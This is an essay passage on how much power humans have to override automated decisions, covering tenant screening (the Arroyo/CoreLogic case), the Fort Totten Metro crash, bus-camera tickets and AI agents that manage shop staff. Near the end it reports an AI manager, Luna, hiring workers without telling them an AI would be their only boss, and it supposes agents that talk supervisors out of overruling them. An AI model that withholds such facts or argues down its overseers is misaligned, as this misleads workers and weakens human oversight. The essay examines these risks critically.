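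If the extra work holds managers back, those who can refuse with one click should do so more often, and their final rents should be closer to their first estimates. The difference should be largest for small disagreements, because a manager may decide that $10 is not worth five minutes of writing but $150 is. If both groups refuse equally often, the written reason was probably not much of an obstacle, though fear of the regional manager may be holding both groups back. The landlord could test this by leaving some buildings' refusals out of the reports to regional managers.

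The landlord should count refused increases separately from refused reductions, and record rents, discounts and empty flats in both groups. If managers with the easier interface mostly refused increases and their tenants paid less, the old design was probably costing tenants money. If they mostly refused reductions, tenants would have been better off when refusing was hard.

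## Tenant screening: when the manager cannot see the reasons

A property manager who uses RealPage's software can see the recommended rent and compare it with what she knows about the building. A manager who screens applicants with CrimSAFE may see only that an applicant has a disqualifying criminal record, not what he did or when. The software still lets the landlord accept him, but it is doubtful that a manager who sees only the result is using her own judgment when she rejects him.

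American courts spent almost eight years on a case that raised this question. WinnResidential, which manages more than 120,000 homes across the United States, rejected a severely disabled man named Mikhail Arroyo after a CrimSAFE search. His family sued the software's seller, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions (now SafeRent Solutions). The trial judge set out the facts in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (Bryant, 2023). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided the appeal in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026).

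### How CrimSAFE filters records

CrimSAFE searches a database of more than half a billion criminal records for an applicant's name, date of birth and address. The landlord decides in advance which records count by filling in a grid. It has 36 rows, one for each type of offence, and four columns, for felony (serious crime) convictions, felony charges, convictions for lesser offences and charges for lesser offences. In each cell the landlord enters a lookback period of up to 99 years for convictions or seven for charges. If the landlord enters five years for lesser theft charges, a charge from three years ago disqualifies the applicant and one from six years ago does not.

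The landlord cannot change the categories. In 2020, at an earlier stage of the case, Bryant noted that CoreLogic had grouped certain traffic accidents with vandalism, although it conceded that the accidents had no bearing on whether someone would be a suitable tenant. A landlord that wanted to exclude vandals therefore had to exclude those drivers too, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*.

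CoreLogic also sells a cheaper product that shows landlords every record it finds. Among the same applicants, that product reported records for 14% and CrimSAFE for 6%. In its appeal brief, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions (2024) argued that CrimSAFE's filtering therefore leads to acceptances, not refusals. That is true for any landlord who would otherwise have held the filtered-out records against applicants, but the comparison does not show how many landlords would have done so.

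When CrimSAFE finds a record that meets the landlord's criteria, the standard report shows "Record(s) Found", with instructions to verify that the records apply to the applicant and then to follow the landlord's own policy. By default, every user can also open a detailed report with the offence, the filing date and, where available, the outcome. A landlord can hide these details from chosen staff by unticking a box.

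WinnResidential hid the reasons for screening decisions from its on-site staff. An executive explained at the trial that staff might put their own interests first, for example because they earned commission on leases, and that someone more senior should decide. That is a sensible reason to move the decision, provided the senior person then looks at the applicant's record.

### Fourteen months

An accident in July 2015 left Mikhail Arroyo unable to walk, talk or look after himself. By April 2016 he could leave his nursing home. His mother Carmen, his court-appointed conservator (legal guardian), asked to move into a larger flat in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that he could live with her. She told the on-site manager that he was disabled.

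On 26 April the manager entered the applicant's details and received the message "Record(s) Found". She told his mother, Carmen Arroyo, that WinnResidential had turned him down, and gave her CoreLogic's telephone number on a sticky note so she could ask for an explanation. WinnResidential, the manager's employer, also prepared a letter, which the family never received. In it, WinnResidential wrote that CoreLogic had not made the decision and could not give specific reasons for it.

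The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from 2014. The charge was real, and CrimSAFE had applied the landlord's criteria to it correctly. A one-year lookback period for such charges would have filtered it out. Anyone who knew about both the charge and the man's inability to walk could have seen that he was very unlikely to shoplift. The on-site manager knew about his condition but could not see the charge. The executives could look up the charge, but nobody had yet asked them to.

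They also had a recent reason to reconsider their criteria, because on 4 April the federal housing department had warned landlords that they could not justify a policy of excluding people for arrests that had not led to a conviction. CoreLogic sent this guidance to its customers, and on 16 April, ten days before the refusal, a WinnResidential vice president replied that she would discuss it with the company's lawyers.

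Carmen Arroyo called CoreLogic the day after the refusal. In June she sent an incomplete form with a copy of her conservatorship certificate, but the required court seal was not visible on it. CoreLogic's staff then insisted on a power of attorney from her son, who lacked the legal capacity to grant one. The company did not tell her until November that a certificate with a visible seal would be enough. She faxed a copy the next day, but the seal was not visible on that one either, and she did not return CoreLogic's next three calls.

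WinnResidential's regional manager took the matter to the company's vice presidents. Connecticut Fair Housing Center's *Page Proof Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023), the appeal brief for the family and a non-profit that helped them, claims that he could not open the detailed report and that nobody at the company ever opened it to reconsider the application. According to the Second Circuit, Carmen Arroyo learned about the charge from WinnResidential in December 2016, so somebody there evidently knew what it was by then.

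In February 2017 she complained to Connecticut's human rights commission. WinnResidential replied that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings", but trusted CoreLogic's results and based its decisions on them. The regional manager who signed this reply later testified that the company did have a way to obtain the details.

In April the Pennsylvania court withdrew the charge. WinnResidential did not admit Mikhail Arroyo until 23 June 2017, nine weeks later and ten days after the commission held a hearing. In August the company and the building's owner agreed to pay $50,000 and to train staff in fair housing law.

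| Who | Power over the result | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| On-site manager | The software let staff record an acceptance, but her employer wanted senior people to decide | That he was disabled and had a disqualifying record |
| Regional manager | Could take the case to the vice presidents | That he was disabled; could not open the record, according to the plaintiffs |
| Executives | Could admit him and change the criteria | Could open the record at any time |
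| CoreLogic | Could not admit him | Held the record |
| Carmen Arroyo | Could only ask, and later complain | His condition from the start, the charge from December 2016 |

The on-site manager had at most a nominal override, because she lacked the one fact she needed to judge the case. The executives had the authority and could get the information, so they had a practical override once the case reached them.

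The executives would not have needed much time to use their access. In 2018, WinnResidential's criteria produced 762 matches, from 2.2% of its applicants, or fewer than 15 a week for the whole company. At an hour each, one person could have checked them all in less than half a working year. According to Connecticut Fair Housing Center, the trial never made clear when an executive was supposed to open a report. If no procedure referred these cases to the executives, their access was of little use to an applicant whose family did not keep asking.

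### Why the courts ruled for CoreLogic

The Arroyos and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018 under the Fair Housing Act. The act forbids refusing to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or national origin. A practice can violate the act without intent to discriminate if it harms one group disproportionately and has no legitimate justification. Black and Latino Americans are overrepresented in criminal records, and the plaintiffs presented statistics to show that CrimSAFE shut them out of housing more often than other people. Neither court ruled on those statistics, because both first asked whether CoreLogic had made a home unavailable.

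Bryant concluded that it had not. The landlord chose who could see the records, which records mattered, how staff reviewed them and whom to accept. She found that no landlord could reasonably believe CoreLogic made these decisions.

However, CoreLogic had promised in an August 2015 sales proposal that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff". Bryant thought that much of the material with such wording was old and that newer material contradicted it, but this proposal was less than nine months old when the landlord rejected Mikhail Arroyo. The regional manager testified that he had believed CrimSAFE decided who qualified. Bryant did not find him credible, partly because he remembered so little and a more senior colleague contradicted him.

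On 20 February 2026, the Second Circuit upheld the result but corrected part of the reasoning. The act does not exempt any type of company, so a screening firm could be liable in another case. But the judges held that CoreLogic was not the "proximate cause" of this refusal, meaning its role was not closely enough connected to the harm for the law to hold it responsible.

Under a 2017 Supreme Court decision, there must be a direct relation between a defendant's conduct and the harm, and foreseeability alone is not enough. Liability normally goes no further than the first step in the chain of events. The appeal judges treated CoreLogic's supply of the software as the start of that chain. WinnResidential then set the criteria, restricted access to the records and rejected the applicant, so several of the landlord's choices stood between CoreLogic's conduct and the refusal.

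The result depends on which event starts the causal chain. CoreLogic also acted on 26 April 2016, when its software searched for Mikhail Arroyo and produced a report on him. If the chain starts with that report, the refusal followed almost at once, with only the on-site manager in between. The court would probably answer that the report merely applied criteria the landlord had already chosen.

The plaintiffs also complained that CoreLogic gave on-site staff an adverse result without the facts behind it. The judges replied that the default setting showed staff everything and that WinnResidential had changed it. They added that the leasing agent had not followed the instruction to verify the record. But she could not have checked the record herself and could at most have passed the case to somebody with access. In effect, the court treated the landlord as a single decision-maker, so it did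 not matter for causation that one employee gave the refusal and others could see the facts.

The plaintiffs also relied on *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), where biased supervisors made complaints about a hospital worker and an executive who did not share their bias dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable for the supervisors' bias, under what lawyers call the "cat's paw" theory. The Second Circuit thought the comparison failed because CoreLogic had supplied accurate information, selected by the landlord's own criteria, so WinnResidential was not a "mere conduit" for someone else's policy.

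This is the most convincing part of the ruling. When WinnResidential's executives filled in the grid, they made a real decision about applicants in general, and the software carried it out. Nothing in the court records suggests that, on 26 April, anyone considered whether this charge made this man an unsuitable tenant. The on-site manager announced a result that was legally her employer's, because the employer had written the rule and could have made an exception.

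### The case for holding the vendor responsible

The plaintiffs accepted that landlords set the criteria and can override the result. They argued that an adverse report still makes a home harder to get, because the applicant starts out rejected and has to persuade somebody to reverse the decision. If the staff he deals with do not know what the record is, they cannot weigh its seriousness or tell him what to explain. The judges answered that many people do things that make housing harder to obtain, and that the act does not provide a remedy for all of them.

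At trial, the plaintiffs proposed that CoreLogic include the underlying record with every adverse report and stop flagging both charges without a conviction and convictions more than nine years old. One of their experts testified that people who go about five to nine years without an arrest are then roughly as likely to offend as the general population.

Sending the record to on-site staff would have given the manager the missing fact, but it would also have brought back the executives' worry about commissions. The software could instead send each record to a trained reviewer and withhold the refusal until she had opened the record and given a reason. CrimSAFE already had a weaker feature, which emailed refusal letters after a delay so that the landlord could cancel them, but WinnResidential did not use it for this building. Even with that feature, a landlord too busy to cancel the letters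 would refuse people by default.

The US government supported the plaintiffs in November 2023, when the Department of Justice compared screening companies to property insurers, which courts had already held liable under the act. A bank will not lend on an uninsured house, so, as one court put it, "No insurance, no loan; no loan, no house". The bank's power to waive this requirement did not excuse the insurers. The government argued that, by the same reasoning, a vendor's lack of control over the final decision is relevant to causation but should not decide that question.

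The comparison is imperfect because an insurer applies its own criteria when it refuses a customer, while CrimSAFE applied the landlord's. It fits better where the vendor's design limited the landlord's choices, as with the category that combined vandalism and driving offenses.

The government also wanted the trial court to consider how often the landlord departed from CrimSAFE's recommendations, in effect its override rate. A low rate could mean that the criteria were well chosen or that nobody read the records, so a court would also have to ask how many of the detailed reports anyone had opened before a refusal went out.

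The appeal ruling also made such cases harder to bring. The Second Circuit dismissed the fair housing centre's own claim because an organisation cannot create a right to sue by spending money to investigate and oppose a practice. A similar centre would have to show a more direct injury to its work or find a rejected applicant willing to sue, though many applicants never learn why a landlord turned them down.

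### Scores instead of records: *Louis v. SafeRent*

CoreLogic faced a related lawsuit in Massachusetts under its new name, SafeRent. *Louis v. SafeRent* concerned the score the company calculated for each applicant, partly from credit history. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in 2021, and the management company rejected her because of her score. The plaintiffs alleged that the score did not account for vouchers, which pay part of the rent from public funds. According to Louis, when she tried to appeal, the management company replied that it could not override the screening result.

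If so, the landlord's staff did not believe they had even nominal power to override the decision. In July 2023, the same month as Bryant's ruling, a federal judge in Massachusetts let the central discrimination claims against SafeRent go ahead. The two rulings do not directly conflict, because the Massachusetts judge only had to decide whether the allegations were plausible, while Bryant had heard ten days of evidence.

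The parties settled for about $2.3 million, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. For five years, it may not give landlords a score for applicants who use housing vouchers, or use a score to recommend accepting or declining them, unless an independent organisation has validated the score. Landlords can still obtain the background information itself.

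Without a score or a recommendation, the manager has to read the applicant's history and form a view, and she can consider that a voucher covers much of the rent. But the settlement does not give her more time to read, and a landlord can still tell its staff to reject anyone with an old debt.

A score also weakens the argument that protected CoreLogic in Connecticut. WinnResidential, the landlord in that case, chose which offences counted and could look up the record behind any result. When a vendor supplies a score, the vendor decides how much each item in the applicant's history matters, and the landlord may be unable to find out. A court could more easily conclude that such a landlord was merely applying the vendor's criteria. No court decided this in *Louis*, because the case never reached trial.

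### Who answers for the refusal

After the Second Circuit's decision, a vendor in Connecticut, New York or Vermont has a fairly clear way to limit its liability under the Fair Housing Act. It can let the landlord choose the criteria, show staff the full record by default and remind them that the decision is theirs. It may still sell a setting that hides the record from staff, because the landlord switches it on. The vendor's liability does not depend on whether staff can act on the reminder, though that would matter under the European test of meaningful human involvement.

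The landlord is still accountable for the refusal. WinnResidential's contract with CoreLogic made it solely responsible for using the reports lawfully, and the Second Circuit attributed the refusal to WinnResidential's choices. The on-site manager did not become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, since her employer and the building's owner paid the settlement. There is a good case for holding the landlord accountable, because only the landlord could have sent each record to someone with the authority to make an exception.

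Liability gives a landlord a reason to pay for that review only if refusals lead to claims often enough. If each check took an hour of a reviewer's time at $50, checking WinnResidential's 762 matches in 2018 would have cost about $38,000. The review would be worthwhile financially if it prevented one $50,000 settlement roughly every 16 months. Carmen Arroyo needed eight months and the help of a fair housing organisation just to find out which record had kept her son in a nursing home. A landlord whose rejected applicants give up sooner faces fewer claims and can save money by skipping the review.

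## Transit: when there is too little time to intervene

WinnResidential had fourteen months to reverse its refusal of Mikhail Arroyo, but on 22 June 2009 the operator of a Washington Metro train had a few seconds to avoid hitting a train stopped on the track ahead. She pressed the emergency brake, but the trains collided at about 49 mph, killing her and eight passengers.

She had the authority to stop the train and a working brake, but she had no sign that the automatic system had failed until she saw the other train, and by then it was almost too late. Transit agencies and unions disagree about how much protection someone in her position can offer. Other transit decisions allow more time. Controllers may have minutes to reroute a train, and a city has days to approve a traffic fine. If time were the only obstacle, controllers and the people who review fines should catch far more errors than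 she could.

### How the system lost a train

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The train was in automatic train operation, in which software controls acceleration, speed and braking while the operator watches the track and the console. A separate protection system keeps trains apart, whether software or a person is driving. It divides the track into blocks and sends each train a speed command based on whether the blocks ahead are occupied. A train that receives no speed command has to stop.

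Equipment at one end of a block of track detects trains by sending a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the system treats the block as occupied when the signal does not arrive. Engineers call this design fail-safe because, if the signal is lost for another reason, trains should stop unnecessarily rather than collide.

Near Fort Totten station, the equipment for one block had begun to produce a false signal that resembled the real one. The receiver picked up this false signal even when a train was in the block, so the system treated the block as empty. This happened with almost every train for five days, but the trains had enough momentum to roll into the next block. On 22 June, a train slowed by congestion entered the block at only about 25 mph. It lost its speed commands and came to a stop entirely inside the 738-foot block, where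 the system could not detect it.

The train behind had already stopped automatically. About 17 seconds later, the system gave it a speed command of 55 mph, and it accelerated towards the hidden train. They collided within 48 seconds.

### What the operator could see

Investigators later repeated the approach with similar trains at the same time of day. A curve and a fence limited the view, so the operator could have seen part of the stopped train from about 1,180 feet but its whole rear only from 470 feet. In the NTSB's simulation, the trains would still have collided at 24 mph if she had braked the instant the whole rear came into view, and at 44 mph if she had braked three seconds later. The NTSB could not determine her reaction time, but the actual impact was faster than 44 mph, which suggests that she braked slightly later than that.

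The distance a train needs to stop is

v × t + v² / 2a,

where v is its speed, t the operator's reaction time and a the rate of braking. If the train was travelling at 55 mph, the simulation implies that emergency braking reduced its speed by about 5.6 feet per second every second. With three seconds to react, the approximate distances are as follows:

| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
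|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | 155 feet | 235 feet | 390 feet |
| 55 mph | 240 feet | 580 feet | 820 feet |
| 75 mph | 330 feet | 1,080 feet | 1,410 feet |

At 55 mph, the operator would have had to start reacting about 820 feet from the other train, when she could see only part of it. She would also have had to realise that it was stationary and that the software was not going to brake. She had driven trains for only a few months, but the NTSB thought the system had probably stopped her behind other trains often enough for her to trust it. When it stopped her train that afternoon, she told her passengers there was a train ahead, although she could not yet see one.

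### An operator who preferred manual control

The operator of the stopped train had been driving it manually, against Metro's rules. In August 2008, Metro had removed him from service three times for stopping his six-car train by hand at the end of the platform, where eight-car trains stop, because he did not trust the automatic system to position it correctly. Managers said they removed him because his manual driving delayed trains. He kept driving manually, citing a rule that gave operators "the ultimate and final responsibility" for their passengers' safety.

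The NTSB thought that the rule allowed operators to depart from procedure only in unusual circumstances, and that this operator had given no evidence to justify doing so. Manual mode would not have protected against the fault near Fort Totten, because the block failed to detect trains in either mode. Driving well below the permitted speed may even have made his train more likely to stop inside the block, though congestion could have slowed an automatic train there too.

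After the crash, Metro ordered every operator to drive manually and to stop at the eight-car marker, as he had been doing. His case shows that an employer can hold operators responsible for safety and still penalise them for acting on their own judgement. It does not show how many others gave up manual driving to avoid trouble.

### Eight thousand alarms a week

Controllers at Metro's operations centre had more time to intervene than the operators. Software routed trains and adjusted schedules, and controllers could step in with their own instructions. They could not change the speed commands that kept trains apart, but they could radio an operator or change some signals.

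The software raised an alarm when a block appeared occupied with no train in it, or empty with a train in it. According to the NTSB, this happened about 8,000 times a week, or roughly once every 75 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 blocks caused most of the alarms. If each alarm took five minutes to check, a week's alarms would take 667 hours, which is full-time work for nearly 17 people.

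Metro dealt with the volume of these alarms by classifying them as minor, so the software cleared each one after 60 seconds if no controller responded, much like auto-accept. The software also removed a train from the screen, without an alarm, if it had gone undetected for 30 seconds. Metro needed this rule to remove more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week that faulty circuits had created, but it could also remove a real train from the screen.

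The NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to notice the coming collision or warn either operator. But several alarms had occurred around Fort Totten in the five days before the crash. Controllers had little chance of acting on one alarm in time, but an engineer who reviewed all five days of alarms might have found the fault. Metro could also have repaired the 100 worst blocks, which would have removed more than half of the alarms and made the rest easier to take seriously.

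Maintenance crews had the best opportunity to intervene. After two near-collisions in 2005, Metro's engineers introduced a test that simulated a train at three points in a block. A crew replaced part of the Fort Totten block's equipment five days before the crash, and mechanics checked it the next day. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew the three-point procedure, which would have revealed the fault.

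### Automatic operation returns

Metro's trains ran manually for the next 15 years. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC) approved automatic operation for the Red Line in December 2024 and for the other lines in May and June 2025, according to its *Red Signal Overrun at West Falls Church Yard* (2026). Operators remain in the cab to watch the track and the doors. Mass Transit's *WMATA to begin first phase of automatic train operation on Red Line* reports that they are still responsible for passengers' safety.

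Trains on the new service soon had trouble stopping in the right place. Overrunning a station can endanger track workers or leave passengers unable to use all the doors. By early April 2025, the WMSC (2025) had counted 217 station overruns in automatic mode and 21 in manual mode. These counts do not establish which mode is more accurate, because most Red Line trains may have been running automatically. A better comparison is with 2023, when operators drove all passenger trains and Metro reported 144 overruns, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations Presented at October 22 2024* (2024). Metro expected about 360 a year in automatic mode.

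Some of the overruns happened because operators had intervened. Metro identified two buttons as potential causes, one that stopped automatic operation and another that cancelled a station stop. Under new instructions described in WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025), operators were never to press the cancel button. They were to press the stop button only if the programmed station stop was lost or if the train was still going faster than 20 mph at a marker 150 feet from the stopping point. At 20 mph, a train covers that distance in about five seconds. With a numerical limit, operators don't have to judge in that time whether the train is braking hard enough.

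Metro disabled the cancel button on its older cars in May 2025, according to *Automatic Train Operations Update*, a presentation by a senior Metro manager (Sundaram, 2025). Removing the override was reasonable if operators mostly used it by mistake, though the commission wanted to see the engineering assessment behind the decision. Sundaram reports that 99.98% of more than 1.15 million automatic stops on the Red Line were in the right place. Roughly 230 were not, so Metro's percentage is broadly consistent with the commission's count.

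Operators still have to drive in rail yards, in severe weather, during some signal failures and when trains in both directions share one track, so they take over in some of the hardest conditions with less practice than before. Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, said that Metro also runs trains manually at other times to keep operators "very sharp on their skill set" (Bonk, 2025, *Metro takes next steps toward full automation of rail system*).

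Taking over can be dangerous too. WMSC's *Improper Vehicle Movement events presented at the March 17 2026 Meeting* (2026) describes a Red Line operator who switched to manual mode without permission in March 2025 and moved the train without speed commands. A missing speed command may be a fault, but it may also mean another train is ahead.

### Bus cameras and human review

New York's buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops. Software selects possible violations, and city employees review them before the city issues a fine. The reviewers don't have to decide while the bus is moving, so they have time to look at the street, the map and the rules.

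In 2024 the system nevertheless ticketed about 3,800 vehicles by mistake on two routes, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of them were parked legally, in spaces the software's map did not include. One driver, George Han, received about ten tickets. Fines rise from $50 to $250 with repeat offences, according to the City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations*, so ten tickets within a year would cost $2,000.

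The other 3,000 or so tickets were for vehicles recorded during a 60-day period when drivers should have received only warnings. A reviewer could not have found this error by studying the photograph, because the vehicle may well have been blocking the bus lane. She would have needed to know when fines began on that route.

Some of the mistaken tickets for legally parked vehicles should have been easier to catch. Another driver, Johnatan Cuji, said the photograph on his ticket showed him outside the bus lane. The city's transport department said a person reviews every violation its automated cameras record. It would not say how many reviewers it had or how they had missed the errors.

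The workload may be part of the explanation. The city's cameras, including those for speeding and red lights, produce more than 40,000 violations a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing a day's violations would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. At two minutes each, it would take 167 people. A city can therefore create a shortage of time even when the decision is not urgent. To find out whether this city had done so, an auditor would need the reviewers' hours, the time they spent on each case and the share of tickets they rejected.

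Reviewers would not have discovered the wrong start date even with more time. Errors like this affect a whole route at once, so one person who checks the map and the date before fines begin can prevent thousands of mistaken fines. Someone should also look for patterns across tickets, because ten fines for one car in the same place are suspicious even if ten reviewers each found the photograph they saw convincing.

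The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, cancelled the mistaken tickets, refunded payments and corrected the map and the timing. A spokesman for Hayden AI, which supplies the cameras, called the problem "a configuration issue" that had nothing to do with the AI, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025). The distinction makes no difference to a driver who was wrongly ticketed, but it suggests that reviewers need to check the system's settings as well as whether it recognizes vehicles correctly.

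There is a good case for keeping the cameras. The MTA reports that on routes with automated enforcement, buses are 5% faster on average, collisions have fallen by 20% and vehicles block bus stops 40% less often. These figures do not show how much of the change the cameras caused, but passengers who cannot afford another way to travel benefit from any real improvement.

### Intervening earlier

Supporters of automatic trains argue that software drives more consistently than people. Sundaram reports that no Red Line train in automatic mode passed a red signal between December 2024 and early June 2025, while three trains did so on lines where operators were driving. Metro also expected automatic operation to cut the Red Line's end-to-end journey from 70 minutes to 62.

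The safety comparison is weaker than it looks, because operators drive in the yards and in conditions where automatic mode is not allowed. Trains across the system also continued to pass red signals. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop and Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) counts 11 cases in the first half of 2026, up from an average of about one a month in 2025. It is hard to say how much safer automatic driving is without knowing how many red signals trains approached in each mode.

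Honolulu has run trains without drivers for three years. The project's director said that automation had caused no accidents or injuries, according to Infobae's *Algunos sistemas de transporte público de EEUU están considerando operar trenes* (2026). This is encouraging, but three years is too short a period to rule out rare disasters. Metro had been running for 33 years when the Fort Totten crash happened. By the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of years observed without an accident, Honolulu's true accident rate could still be as high as one a year.

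If an operator cannot intervene in time, someone has to limit the danger beforehand. The simplest way is a speed limit. On the assumptions used in the table, an operator approaching Fort Totten at just under 40 mph could have stopped after the whole rear of the train ahead came into view. But Metro has raised its top speed to 75 mph on some outer stretches, and lower limits would lose some of the time that automation saves. Engineers can instead lower speeds only where there is a problem. WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025) reports that they did this at one station in August 2025 to help automatic trains stop in the right place.

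Automatic stops can react faster than a person, but the Fort Totten block was already supposed to be fail-safe. The protection system relied only on which blocks appeared occupied at that moment. If it had also kept track of trains that had entered a block without leaving it, it could have held the second train back. The NTSB recommended a similar check that would alert staff in real time when a train disappeared from the data.

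Regulators can intervene even earlier by refusing to approve a system. In April 2025, the WMSC told Metro not to extend automatic operation to other lines until it had dealt with the overruns. The commission had almost four months of data and did not have to keep the trains on schedule. By early June, overruns on the Red Line had fallen 70% from their initial level, according to Sundaram, though some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

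A regulator also needs real power to overrule an operator. The committee that oversaw Metro in 2009 had little such power. It could not compel Metro to follow its own safety rules, and committee members needed Metro's permission to enter Metro property.

New York's warning period for bus cameras was another early safeguard. It was meant to expose errors before anyone had to pay, but the software started issuing fines before the period ended. The city could keep fines switched off on each new route until a named official had checked a sample of the warnings and approved the switch to fines. That official would make one decision per route and have weeks to prepare for it.

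Metro plans to automate the Red Line fully, perhaps by 2032 or 2033. In April 2026, its board approved a $913 million programme that includes new signals and platform doors to keep people off the track. The next level of automation must pass Metro's safety certification before it is used on passenger trains (FOX 5 DC, *WMATA to vote on budget plan that includes Red Line automation*, 2026). The union that represents Metro's operators thinks the plan is premature and wants existing equipment repaired first (Ryan, *Metro board gives green light to plan to fully automate Red Line*, 2026).

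John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, warned that evacuating a train without staff could be risky, according to Infobae. This argument holds even if no one could brake in time. After the Fort Totten crash, the operator of the struck train walked back through the cars, moved passengers away from smoke and climbed down to the track. He then reported the collision and asked the control centre to cut the power, because passengers were on the ground near the electrified rail. Streetsblog USA's *The Simple Design Change That Could Open the Doors to Automated Rail* (2026) describes a future Metro employee who would work as an attendant outside the cab. An attendant could take the same steps as the Fort Totten operator without driving the train.

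## What an AI system should do when its supervisor has little power to overrule it

The protection system near Fort Totten sent a train a speed command of 55 mph with no sign that it might be wrong. CrimSAFE showed an on-site manager only the words "Record(s) Found". Some companies now give decisions to AI agents, which are language models (programs that read and write text) connected to tools such as email, a staff rota or a rent ledger. An agent can explain a recommendation, answer questions about it and point out cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

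An agent can also compare how long a supervisor took to approve a document with the document's length. At 240 words a minute, she can read only 120 words in 30 seconds, so if she approves a 300-word notice in that time, she cannot have finished it, let alone the tenant's file. Ordinary software can log review times too, but an agent can raise the problem while she is still working and offer her a shorter list. Although it cannot protect her from her employer, it could give her some of the time and information she lacks.

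The same fluency can make it harder for her to overrule an agent. If she objects that a tenant has always paid on time, the agent can reply within seconds with several plausible reasons to send the notice anyway, even if the notice is wrong.

### Whether explanations and stated doubt help

Explanations have a mixed record. In the experiment with 220 clinicians, a simple explanation attached to a wrong recommendation led to worse choices. One likely reason is that many explanations don't make a recommendation easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People's overreliance on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. A line from the rent ledger that a manager can verify at a glance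 should therefore help more than a well-written paragraph about the tenant's payment history.

An AI system seems to help people judge its answers somewhat better when it states its doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less and were right more often, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

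In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a landlord who chose software based on managers' preferences might reject the most effective design.

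These participants did not have to fear an employer or clear a queue of cases by a deadline. The results are a reason to try such designs with property managers, but they do not show how many wrong notices a manager would catch.

### AI agents as managers

*Your manager might be asking AI* (Gilman, 2025) reports that managers have begun using AI for major personnel decisions. The startup Andon Labs has gone further and put AI agents in charge of human staff. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, it gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude language models. SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, interviewed applicants and hired two people, but did not tell them in the interviews that an AI would be their only boss. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for opening day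 and had to find somebody at the last minute.

Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. When it opened the shop, it promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now" (Fortune, 2026). News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that a monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule, and that staff can then step in through the messaging service Slack.

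In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy in the spring and then lost track of it. The company prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after the company asked it to think more carefully about the worker's fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

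The humans in this case had plenty of power over the software. They chose when Luna looked at the worker's record, and the change from a warning to a dismissal came after their second question. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the term "faux automation" for decisions that look automated but depend heavily on people. A worker in this position could easily direct a complaint at the AI when the employer's question had mattered more. An agent could show the employer's influence by recording its first recommendation, each later question and the point at which it changed its answer.

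Andon Labs replayed the case on seven models and, in a post quoted in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, wrote that most would have done the same. If the replay included the same follow-up question, that question may partly explain the agreement. Lukas Petersson, who runs the company, said it would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical, which is a narrower test than whether dismissal was the best decision. He also said a human boss would probably have acted sooner. Luna was still lenient about lateness after the dismissal. In July, a worker who had announced a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged it as "no issue", according to News Anyway.

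Staff at a café the company runs in Stockholm corrected its agent, Mona, themselves. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven but gave way when the staff, who knew the kitchen, pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. By then the eggs had already arrived. Fortune reports that the café later passed a Swedish labour inspection, which is reassuring about working conditions in general but does not establish whether staff could have refused a bad shift as easily as they rejected the cooking suggestion.

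These workplaces are small, and their owner wants to study what the agents do. Andon Labs said in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers its earlier vending machines, that it had few enough machines to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. A landlord with 10,000 flats could not do the same, and would have less interest in publishing the system's mistakes.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

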